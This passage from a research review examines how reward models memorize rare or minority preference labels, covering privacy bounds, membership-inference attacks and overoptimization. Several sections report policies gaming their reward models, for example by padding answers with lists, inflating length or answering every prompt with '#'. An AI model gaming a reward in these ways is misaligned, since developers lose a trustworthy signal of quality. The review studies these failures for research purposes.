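$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability much as the logistic function does. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The model didn't know which goal applied. Variation between answers' mean scores accounted for 89% of the total variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined them. The method had detected the hidden difference.

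Using the spread also made the reward model prefer harmful answers less often. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred the harmful one 25% of the time. A variant of the new method that scored each answer at the low end of its range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. However, the hidden context in this test was one of two labelling goals, each with tens of thousands of examples, and finding one annotator with unusual values is much harder.

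When a pair has only one label, the formula works against its purpose of capturing disagreement. Once the model gives the recorded winner the higher mean, shrinking either standard deviation lowers the loss. Training therefore pushes the model to predict that people agree, unless similar pairs show disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training a similar model to predict the share of annotators who chose each option, including ties and slight preferences. In the table, "detection" is the probability that the model ranks a random pair that annotators disagreed on as more contested than a random pair they agreed on.

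| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Standard, all labels | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Spread, trained with the formula above | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Spread, matched to annotators' shares | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |

The last method detects disagreement without losing accuracy, but its score of 0.62 is modest, and it needs several labels per pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes training a group of reward models to reproduce such shares together. Most comparisons in one of its source datasets had a single annotator, and the researchers kept only comparisons with at least two because the method could not use lone labels.

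### Learning the annotator instead of the task

If a few people produce most of a dataset, a model can learn their habits and appear to have learned the task. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) demonstrated this with BERT, a language model, on three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowd workers. Adding the writer's identity to each example raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The model could also often identify the most productive writers from their text alone.

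The researchers then tested the model on writers it had never seen. On one dataset, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points compared with a random split. On the largest dataset, which had 380 writers, the changes were small and went in both directions. When they moved a few of a productive writer's examples into the training data, accuracy on the rest of that writer's examples rose by 10 to 20 points on the two smaller datasets. The model had therefore done worse on those examples because they were unfamiliar, not because they were especially difficult.

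Preference annotators usually choose between machine-written texts, which leaves fewer personal traces. In the closest equivalent test, the InstructGPT team divided its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Learning about the particular annotators seems to have raised accuracy by about three percentage points. But OpenAI had selected these annotators partly for their agreement with its researchers, so they probably differed less from one another than members of the public do. In Verhoeven and colleagues' more varied data, reward models picked up traces of the wave in which annotators were recruited.

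When twenty people supply most of the labels, their tastes can shape the assistant's manner even if each label has a low memorization score.

### One reward model per person

If people want different things, developers could train a separate reward model for each person. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of personalizing reward models on three datasets, using a 7-billion-parameter language model.

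The clearest result for minority views came from a dataset with eight simulated users. The majority's choice matched one user's preferences only 33% of the time. A reward model shared by all users failed to predict this user's preferences, but one trained only on this user's choices succeeded. A method that learns shared and personal preferences together was up to 6% more accurate than individual models on average, but it served the minority user only partly. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when the result is worse for the user whom personalization was supposed to help.

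The researchers took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences. Its performance on tests of those abilities fell by up to 20%, a loss they call a personalization tax. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the preferences themselves, since any narrow fine-tuning can make a model worse at things the new data don't cover.

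These simulated users were much easier to personalize for than people, because each was itself a reward model that labeled a given pair the same way every time and could label as many pairs as the researchers wanted. The only dataset with human choices covered five prolific annotators from OpenAI's summarization project, who each agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time. On that dataset, personalization had little effect, good or bad.

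Real people also provide much less data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that the median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Splitting a dataset by person would leave each reward model with more kinds of prompt that appear only once in its training data, so individual models might have to memorize more. One method in Dong and colleagues' study adapted to new users from only 30 to 300 pairs and nearly matched individual models trained on far more, although again the users were simulated.

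### Dropping the odd label out

A developer with limited data on a rare prompt has a reasonable argument for discarding labels that look wrong. If a view is rare and mistakes are common, most labels that seem to express it will be mistakes. Discussion also resolves a lot of disagreement. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they discussed. Some may have deferred to a colleague, but many had probably overlooked something.

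The procedure behind HelpSteer3-Preference can remove minority judgments from the training labels. Annotators rated each pair from −3, for a much better first answer, to +3, for a much better second one. Suppose five people rate the inheritance letters +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3. The procedure keeps the three ratings closest to each other, +2, +2 and +1, and records a clear preference for the second letter, discarding the two ratings that strongly favored the first. If only three people had rated the pair, at +2, +2 and −2, the procedure would have dropped it as too subjective or poorly judged. The dataset's kappa of 0.89 is therefore partly a result of the filtering, and is a poor measure of how often people agree.

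Wang, Zeng and colleagues' reward models beat earlier results on two standard tests by about ten points. That supports careful data collection in general, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of dropping dissenting annotators, and a benchmark of clear-cut cases wouldn't show what was lost by removing them.

Other evidence is less favourable to filtering. When OpenAI's researchers left out summarization labels that annotators felt less sure about, their reward models generally became less accurate, and leaving out workers with low agreement didn't help. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that selecting for agreement may leave only comparisons that teach a model something superficial. Filters from the label-noise experiments raised average accuracy in some cases, but average accuracy doesn't show whose preferences the filters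 removed.

Using language models as annotators raises the same problem, though it is harder to see. In *TaP*'s check, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. The models' labels are more consistent, but perhaps only because the models share habits. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes using language models under human guidance to label preference data, but still raises the question of whether one reward model can capture the full range of human preferences.

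A filter can check a true singleton only against the reward model's own prediction, so it removes both annotators' mistakes and sincere minority choices. Asking the annotator again would better distinguish the two, and asking a few more people would show how widely others share the view. Developers could afford to do both if they asked the extra questions only about prompts that resemble nothing else in the data.

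## Privacy studies: limiting or detecting the trace of one label

A person's choice between two answers about a political controversy can reveal what that person believes. Privacy researchers therefore develop training methods that limit how much any single record can change a model, and attacks that check whether a record left a trace. Both help researchers study memorization. If a reward model stays just as accurate under such a limit, memorizing individual labels contributes little to its accuracy. If an outsider can work out which records the developers trained it on, the model has stored something about those records.

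### A ceiling on memorization

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about a training method. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models. A method M is ε-differentially private if

$$P(M(D)\in S)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S).$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and at ε = 0 the record has no effect at all.

This puts a limit on label memorization. Let S be the models that rank the two inheritance letters as the annotator did. Call the probability of getting such a model *p* if the annotator's record is in the data and *q* if it isn't, so that *p* − *q* is Feldman's memorization score. Applying the guarantee once to S and once to all the other models gives

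$$p\le e^{\varepsilon}q,\qquad 1-q\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p).$$

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

$$p-q\;\le\;\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

The ceiling is about 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and over 0.99 at ε = 8. It also applies to the average probabilities that Verhoeven and colleagues used.

This derivation assumes pure differential privacy. Many training methods satisfy only an approximate version, which adds a small number δ to the right side of the definition. A typical δ of 0.00001 barely changes the ceiling.

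The ceiling applies to one record at a time. If *k* records change together, *k*ε replaces ε, so labels that agree can have a large combined effect:

| Labels that agree | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

At ε = 0.1, a model may learn a preference that 50 labels share but almost nothing from one that occurs once. An unusual annotator who supplies many labels can still visibly influence the model. PRISM participants supplied 41 pairs on average, and the ceiling for 41 labels together is 0.97.

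### Protecting the label or the whole record

Researchers disagree about which parts of a preference record need protecting. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) protects the whole record, because a prompt can be sensitive too. Its example is a software engineer with early-onset Parkinson's disease who asks about changing medication. DP-SGD, the usual method for protecting whole records, shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed size and adds random noise to each update. The noise mostly hides a lone label's gradient, though a pattern that thousands of pairs share can still stand out.

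*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) protects only the label, since the prompts and answers in many preference datasets are already public. The two datasets in the definition then contain the same letters, with one choice reversed. The ceiling therefore limits the difference between training on the annotator's choice and training on the reverse, but not what the model learns from the text of the letters. It no longer directly limits Feldman's score, which compares training on the pair with leaving it out.

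The simplest way to protect labels is to flip each one at random before training, with probability 1/(*e*^ε + 1), or 27% at ε = 1. A model that then memorized every label it received would reach the ceiling exactly. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds on the error in estimating rewards under label privacy, both when the developer receives only randomized labels and when it holds the real ones.

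Random flipping also biases training, because the wrong labels cancel part of the effect of the correct ones. PrivDPO, a method by Jiang and colleagues, removes this bias, but its random pushes on the model are larger. Jiang and colleagues show that flipping a label changes the gradient along only one direction, so PrivDPO randomizes only that part, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to the whole gradient. Suppose the model is undecided between the two letters, so that ordinary training would push it towards the recorded choice with strength 0.5. At ε = 1, PrivDPO pushes with strength 1.08, towards that choice 73% of the time and away from it 27% of the time, so the average push is still 0.5 towards it.

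This is algebraically equivalent to flipping labels at random and then using the corrected loss from the label-noise experiments. It has the same weakness with a lone label, which gets a single push with a 27% chance of going the wrong way.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

Jiang and colleagues trained policies directly on Anthropic's preference pairs, making one pass. They measured how often each policy favored the human-preferred answer in new pairs, relative to its starting model:

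| Model | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 66.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% |

Label privacy lowered accuracy by one to three points at ε = 1 and by five to six at ε = 0.5. These figures come mostly from single runs, and results typically vary by about a point. The average score gap shrank much more than accuracy did, falling for Llama from 0.49 to 0.36 at ε = 1 and to 0.19 at ε = 0.5.

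Protecting whole records reduced accuracy far more. With DP-SGD at ε = 16, the Qwen model reached only 55%, against 64% without privacy. The guarantee at ε = 16 allows practically complete memorization, so the limit on memorization can't explain the drop. The test loss barely changed during training, which suggests that the noise kept the model from learning even patterns that many labels share. A large drop in accuracy under privacy is therefore poor evidence that a model needed to memorize.

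The earliest of these studies, *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023), had the same problem. It used DP-SGD to train both a reward model and the GPT-2 policies that summarized Reddit posts, but scored the summaries with a separate reward model that had no privacy protection.

| Policy | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
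| GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

Even at ε = 8, the private policies scored roughly half as high as the unrestricted ones. But Wu and colleagues made every stage of training private and did not report the reward model's own accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the drop in score came from the reward model.

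*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no loss at ε = 3 and above. I would not rely on its figures, because the paper describes its privacy accounting in two incompatible ways, and its models scored better at ε = 0, where they should learn nothing from the data, than at ε = 1.

Cho and Sun come closest to testing the reward model itself. They made only the reward model private. Any policy that developers derive from it without going back to the preference data has the same privacy guarantee, which limits the trace one label can leave in the policy. They trained on 32,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs and tested on 8,000 others. Accuracy was 58.9% at ε = 0.5, 59.4% at ε = 1 and 59.7% at ε = 2.

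Tightening the ceiling from 0.76 to 0.24 reduced performance by less than a point. This is weaker evidence against a need for memorization than it looks, because Cho and Sun trained only a final scoring layer on top of a fixed language model. Feldman and Zhang found that retraining only the last layer of an image network revealed almost no memorization, so Cho and Sun's reward model may have had little ability to memorize in the first place. The comparison also lacks a model trained without privacy protection.

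### Where the loss falls

None of these studies reports a full-sized reward model that is as accurate at ε = 0.1 as without any limit. Such a result would mean that memorizing single labels could contribute little to accuracy, because at ε = 0.1 no label can raise the probability of its own correct prediction by more than 0.05. Apart from Chen and colleagues' ε = 0, the strictest setting tested was ε = 0.5, where PrivDPO lost at least five points.

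PrivDPO's smaller losses at ε = 1 are more encouraging, but here too a small average loss can include a large loss on rare prompts. If one label is the only evidence about a pair, and the method has no built-in preference for either answer, a private model can rank the pair as recorded at most 73% of the time at ε = 1. If 5% of test pairs depend on such labels and a non-private model would get them all right, privacy would lower accuracy by 27 points on those pairs but only 1.35 points overall, about what Jiang and colleagues measured for Qwen and Llama.

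Feldman predicts that limiting memorization reduces accuracy most for rare groups. None of the studies broke down its results by how rare a prompt was, so nobody has tested this prediction on preference data. Cho and Sun's theory is consistent with it. For a reward model that is linear in *d* features and trained on *n* pairs, they prove that privacy adds an error of order *d*/(*n*²ε²) to the ordinary error of order *d*/*n*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the added error is smaller than the ordinary error once *n* exceeds 1/ε², which is only 100 pairs at ε = 0.1.

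But the proof requires the data to cover every feature well, which is impossible for a feature that occurs in only one pair. Cho and Sun show that some loss is unavoidable by comparing two problems that differ only in which answer is best in one rare context. A private method's output can't depend strongly on the few records that distinguish the two problems, even when the data includes those records.

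### Guessing which pairs the developers used

A membership-inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) introduces one for preference pairs. The attack divides the trained policy's probability for each answer by the starting model's, then subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the chosen answer's. A large difference suggests that the pair was in the training data.

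The table shows the probability that a random training pair gets a higher attack score than a random unseen pair, so guessing would give 0.5. The Stack Exchange pairs are answers to programming questions, ranked by votes. In the film-review pairs, the more positive text is the preferred one.

| Policy | Stack Exchange, direct | Stack Exchange, separate reward model | Film reviews, direct | Film reviews, separate reward model |
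|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Policies trained directly on the Stack Exchange pairs were very easy to attack, while those trained through a separate reward model leaked almost nothing. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to direct training, which fits the policy to the preference pairs themselves. With a separate reward model, the policy instead learns from scores on its own answers.

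The film review results fit the account of memorization from the retraining experiments. Mistral-7B learned to pick the positive review with over 90% accuracy in the first fifth of a pass through the training data, so it could fit most labels without memorizing them individually, and the attack had little to detect. GPT-2, a much weaker model, was easier to attack on the same task.

However, the attack identifies which pairs the developers used. Feng and colleagues did not test whether someone who already knows both answers in a pair could recover which one the annotator chose. They also attacked only the policy, so a score of 0.52 doesn't rule out memorization in the reward model.

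A crude attack on the reward model itself would be to guess that a pair was in the training data whenever the model's ranking matches the recorded label. The attack's success rate on training pairs minus its false-alarm rate on new pairs would equal training accuracy minus test accuracy, which is the average memorization. The attack should therefore work on any reward model that has overfitted, including those Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes.

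### Repeated text and remembered judgments

In an earlier Google DeepMind study, *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu and colleagues looked for a more obvious trace by checking whether a coding assistant reproduced examples from its reward model's training data. They gave the assistant the start of an example and counted the example as memorized if the assistant's continuation nearly matched the original and a control model's did not.

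The final policy reproduced 0.9% of the examples used to train the reward model, while a model fine-tuned directly on the same examples reproduced 17.6%. Two other models given direct preference training reproduced 18.2% and 19.5%. But the extra risk from direct preference training depended heavily on the data. On a second set of examples, which contained invented file paths with people's names, the rate was only 0.6% with direct preference training and zero for the policy trained through a reward model.

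This experiment measured repeated text rather than memorized judgments. The reward model had clearly learned from its labels, since it scored the file-path examples labelled good far above those labelled bad, while a reward model that hadn't trained on them did not. The policy could also pick up the reward model's preferences without copying any examples. When Pappu and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. They suspect that the reward model favoured comments because they made up 40–50% of the lines in one set of examples that were all labelled good.

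A later result also suggests that reinforcement learning passes on little of the text behind a reward. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), fine-tuning a language model on worked solutions to mathematics problems left a much stronger trace of which problems were in the training data than did reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The experiment had no learned reward model, so it is not direct evidence about preference labels. A reward is a poor way to transmit the hundreds of words in an inheritance letter, but the annotator's choice between two letters is a single bit, which a difference in scores can convey.

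## Whether memorized labels change the trained assistant

A memorized label affects users only if it changes what the assistant writes. For that to happen, the policy has to train on prompts like the labeled one, and the reward model has to apply the memorized preference to answers other than the two the annotator compared. Training also has to optimize the reward strongly enough for the policy to sample those answers and learn to write them more often. None of the experiments below follows a single memorized human label through all of these steps, so the evidence has to come from studies of the separate steps.

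### Which prompts the policy meets

In research set-ups, the policy often trains on prompts that the reward model has never seen. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used half of Anthropic's helpfulness data for the reward model and the other half for the policy. Hong and colleagues also used separate prompts for the two models.

With a split like that, the policy never gets the exact request about the inheritance, so the label can affect it only through other prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for such a letter, a policy that trains on 5,000 prompts has a 39% chance of getting at least one. Even if it gets none, the reward model may apply the preference for brevity to other kinds of letter, and a policy that learns to shorten those may shorten this kind too.

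Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, suggests that rare prompts are more dangerous than this because reward models develop separate circuits, meaning groups of neurons that work together, for rare preferences. These circuits would get little training and give unreliable scores, and policies would then drift towards the rare cases and exploit the errors. To prevent this, Liu proposes finding neurons that respond more to rare cases than to common ones, altering their activity to check that they affect the score, and giving the weakest circuits extra training examples.

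This is a position paper with no experiments, so the circuits are a hypothesis. The argument is also incomplete, because a policy controls its answers but not the prompts it gets. It can drift towards unusual answers to those prompts, but not towards requests about inheritances, however badly the reward model scores them.

### From two recorded answers to new ones

Reward models become less reliable when the answers come from an unfamiliar source. Hong and colleagues trained reward models on answers from 17 language models, labeled by another reward model. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A standard reward model's τ was 0.705 on new prompts with answers from the same 17 models, and 0.587 with answers from four other language models. A policy's answers change during training, so the policy gradually becomes an unfamiliar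 source too.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that chance differences in pretraining can change which answers a reward model prefers, even when they barely affect its accuracy. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, all on the same preference data. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point for most tasks and model sizes. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy, especially when the penalty for drift was weak.

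The models for each task disagree even though they trained on the same labels, so much of what a policy learns must depend on how its particular reward model generalizes from those labels. One reward model might extend the annotator's choice to all brief letters, and another only to letters with a certain opening phrase. The same memorized label would then teach two policies different behavior.

### How hard training pushes

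Even if the reward model gives brief letters a high score, the policy has to write one before training can reinforce it. Suppose the policy starts out writing a brief letter 1% of the time. If training samples 16 answers to a prompt, there is a 15% chance that at least one is brief. Over five such prompts, the chance rises to 55%. A label that favours an answer the policy almost never writes may have no effect.

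Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimization against a reward model gets stronger. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the annotators and treated its score as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized against those. As optimization increased, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization.

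They described the true score in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For picking the best of *n* answers and for reinforcement learning, respectively, the curves were

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α is roughly how fast quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. In the first formula, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the improvement is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving β therefore doubles both how far developers can optimize before quality starts to fall and how much improvement they get at the peak.

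Larger reward models and more data both gave better true scores, although reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

A footnote in that paper comes closest to testing whether memorization affects the policy. Gao and colleagues made four passes over the same comparisons instead of one, which should give a reward model more opportunity to memorize them. The true score after optimization didn't change, whereas four times as much new data improved it substantially. This suggests that the extra fitting neither helped nor hurt. But the stand-in for human labelers always chose the answer it scored higher, so its labels contained no mistakes or minority values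 to memorize. Four passes over human labels might give a worse result.

Would scattered wrong labels be enough to make quality fall? Gao and colleagues also worked through a simple case in which the learned score is the true score plus independent noise. If both follow a normal distribution, the share of any gain in the learned score that is real equals

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

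When the noise variance is a third of the variance in quality, three quarters of the gain is real. Noise of this kind makes training less efficient but never lowers the true score, so the observed falls must have another cause. If memorized mistakes mostly act like small independent errors, they would have the same effect and would not produce the collapse that worries developers.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that the KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors, which are rare but sometimes enormous. If errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails, and true quality has no upper limit, selecting for higher scores keeps finding better answers. A lone label with an unbounded score gap, as in the three-option example, might be a source of enormous errors. Whether real reward models contain enough of them to matter is an empirical question.

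Overoptimization also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits policies trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which suggests that the overoptimization came from a shortcut shared by many pairs rather than from individual labels.

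### How much the labels can support

Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimization yields no more gain from the labels. More data helps, but slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

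They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as learners. The largest dataset had 1,000 prompts with 600 answers each, divided into 300 pairs per prompt, so each answer appeared in only one comparison, much like the inheritance letters. In one version, random choices reversed 33.6% of the labels, and the best gain still grew with the amount of data in about the same way.

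A single unreliable label per answer is apparently tolerable when the same prompt has 299 other pairs, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when it has no others. The reversals also fell mostly on pairs with similar scores, where a mistake does the least harm. The close fit describes only the shape of the curve, not how much the noise reduced the reward.

The theory behind the rule describes a reward model that works purely by memory. It assumes that every answer has an independent true reward, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third, and a policy can gain only by reusing answers from the comparisons. The test prompts were new, so the real reward models must have learned something general, and the rule's good fit doesn't show that they work purely by memory. A plain logarithm also fitted almost as well as the square root of the logarithm, and for the smallest model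 with noisy labels it fitted slightly better.

According to the formula, adding one label to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about one part in 7.6 million. As in Feldman's theory, this is an average over all prompts, so the label could still determine everything about one kind of letter.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and trained no policies, so their results leave out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

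### A restraint tested in policy training

Hong and colleagues did train policies. They trace overoptimization to the reward model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent an answer just before the final layer turns them into a score. The score is

$$r = \lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\psi,$$

where *h* is the hidden state, *W* is the final layer's weights and ψ is the angle between them. The length of *W* stayed close to 1 during training. To widen the gap between two answers, then, training has to turn their hidden states or move them further apart, and the lengths of the hidden states became more and more uneven. Hong and colleagues argue that this spread makes scores unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

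Their remedy is to penalize batches whose scores don't sum to zero. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a standard reward model and another against one trained with the penalty. The true score, again supplied by a stand-in, stagnated in the second half of training with the standard model but kept rising with the penalized one. In a larger test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty made the policy's answers 40% shorter and raised its win rate on a chat benchmark by 7%.

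So changing how a reward model fits its labels can visibly change the assistant. Hong and colleagues' claim that the spread in hidden states is the main cause is less clear. A loss designed to increase the spread made reward models less accurate, which supports the claim. But removing the effect of length from the loss also made things worse, so length must carry some useful information.

On RM-Bench, the strongest version of the penalty raised accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on the hard pairs, in which style favours the worse answer, but lowered it from 88.4% to 81.9% on the easy pairs. Overall accuracy barely changed. These results look more like weaker reliance on shortcuts than better treatment of rare labels, which the experiments didn't examine.

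### What ensembles repair

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several models should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five at a time, for example by averaging their scores. They used each ensemble to pick the best of many summaries and measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one from the starting policy. The win rate was 85.3% for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run, and 90% for ensembles from different pretraining runs.

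Ensembles also made overoptimization rarer in reinforcement learning, but they didn't eliminate it. After training on the helpfulness data, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because vague summaries contain fewer details that could be wrong. The reward models in each ensemble tended to give high scores to the same patterns, so averaging their scores couldn't remove the bias.

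The same problem arises when every member memorizes a wrong label. All five models trained on the same pairs, so if they all memorized the mistake and extended it in the same way, averaging their scores would not remove it. If each member had instead trained on a separate portion of the data, only one would have seen the inheritance label, and it would have little effect on the median of the five scores. That would help if the annotator clicked the wrong button, but hurt if the brief letter really was better.

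Ensembles that use less compute are unlikely to help more. *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions designs whose members share one network and differ only in their final layers, and reports that ensembles of separate low-rank adapters resisted exploitation better. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that members need to differ in more than their last stage of training.

### Errors at the top of the scale

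*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reward model's mistakes matter most among the answers it scores highest. The paper uses "tail" to mean the top end of the range of scores, not the long tail of rare cases. A request can be common and still have a few answers in this tail, as with study tips, or be rare and have many mediocre answers outside it, as with a question about an inheritance.

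The formula for the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its score divided by β. Suppose the scores of the starting policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of answers receives 63% of the trained policy's probability, and the bottom tenth receives less than 0.01%. So shuffling the scores in the bottom tenth changes practically nothing, but reversing the order at the top does serious damage to the policy as β gets smaller.

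The effect of a lone wrong label therefore depends on where it places an answer in the ranking, as well as on the size of the mistake. If the label lifts a poor letter from the 20th percentile to the 40th, the policy will still hardly ever write it, but if the label lifts that letter to the top, the policy may write little else. Rare prompts are vulnerable because one label alone may decide which answer ranks highest.

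Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 writes the rubric, a smaller model checks each answer against it, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compares two strong answers and adds criteria that distinguish them. For one medical prompt, it added a requirement to mention urgent imaging.

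The table gives the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model and how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. Ties counted as errors.

| Rubric | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health prompts | Agreement on strong answers | Agreement on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 31.3% | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| After one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
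| After one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| After four varied pairs of great answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The refined rubrics delayed overoptimization, but it still appeared late in training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. This was a deliberate choice to keep the comparison controlled, but it leaves open whether people would agree with the judgments. Rubrics also don't remove the lone-label problem, because each prompt has its own rubric. If GPT-4.1 wrongly requires warmth in a letter giving up a legal claim, there may be no other rubric to correct the mistake.

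### Wrong answer keys

Training in mathematics and programming can do without a learned reward model, because a checker can compare the policy's answer with a recorded solution and give a reward of 1 or 0. Several studies suggested that such training tolerates bad data well. According to Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Shao and colleagues reported that training on entirely wrong solutions scored within 5% of training on correct ones on a standard mathematics test. Lv and colleagues reported a loss of only 3% with randomly flipped rewards.

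Zhu and Kang rechecked the dataset from the first of these studies and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" solutions were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checker failed to match equivalent answers in different formats. After they removed the mislabeled solutions, training on wrong solutions gave accuracy 8–10% lower than training on correct ones, no better than rewarding the policy only for putting its answer in the right format. When 10% of the solutions were wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower.

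Ordinary human errors in training data also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 62% of the examples in a set of 600 database questions with human-written solutions. Models trained on the uncorrected version were 6–12% less accurate.

A different factor, the kind of noise, explains the result with flipped rewards. Independent flips largely cancel out over many attempts, as they do over many preference labels. But a wrong solution in the answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time, so more attempts reinforce that answer.

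A memorized wrong label resembles the faulty answer key. The reward model gives the bad letter the same high score whenever the policy writes it, so the errors don't average out. Zhu and Kang also found that the policy received much higher rewards on the wrong solutions than on the correct ones. The wrong solutions had come from the same language model, so the policy was already inclined to produce them. This supports the idea that a wrong label does most harm when it rewards something the policy already tends to write. That can't fully explain the harm, though, because training on random solutions lowered accuracy below the untrained model's.

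The comparison with rare preference labels is limited because even 10% of a dataset is many labels, and whether a mathematical answer is wrong doesn't depend on who judges it, while preferences can differ between people. Zhu and Kang leave open-ended tasks to future work.

### What human labels still decide

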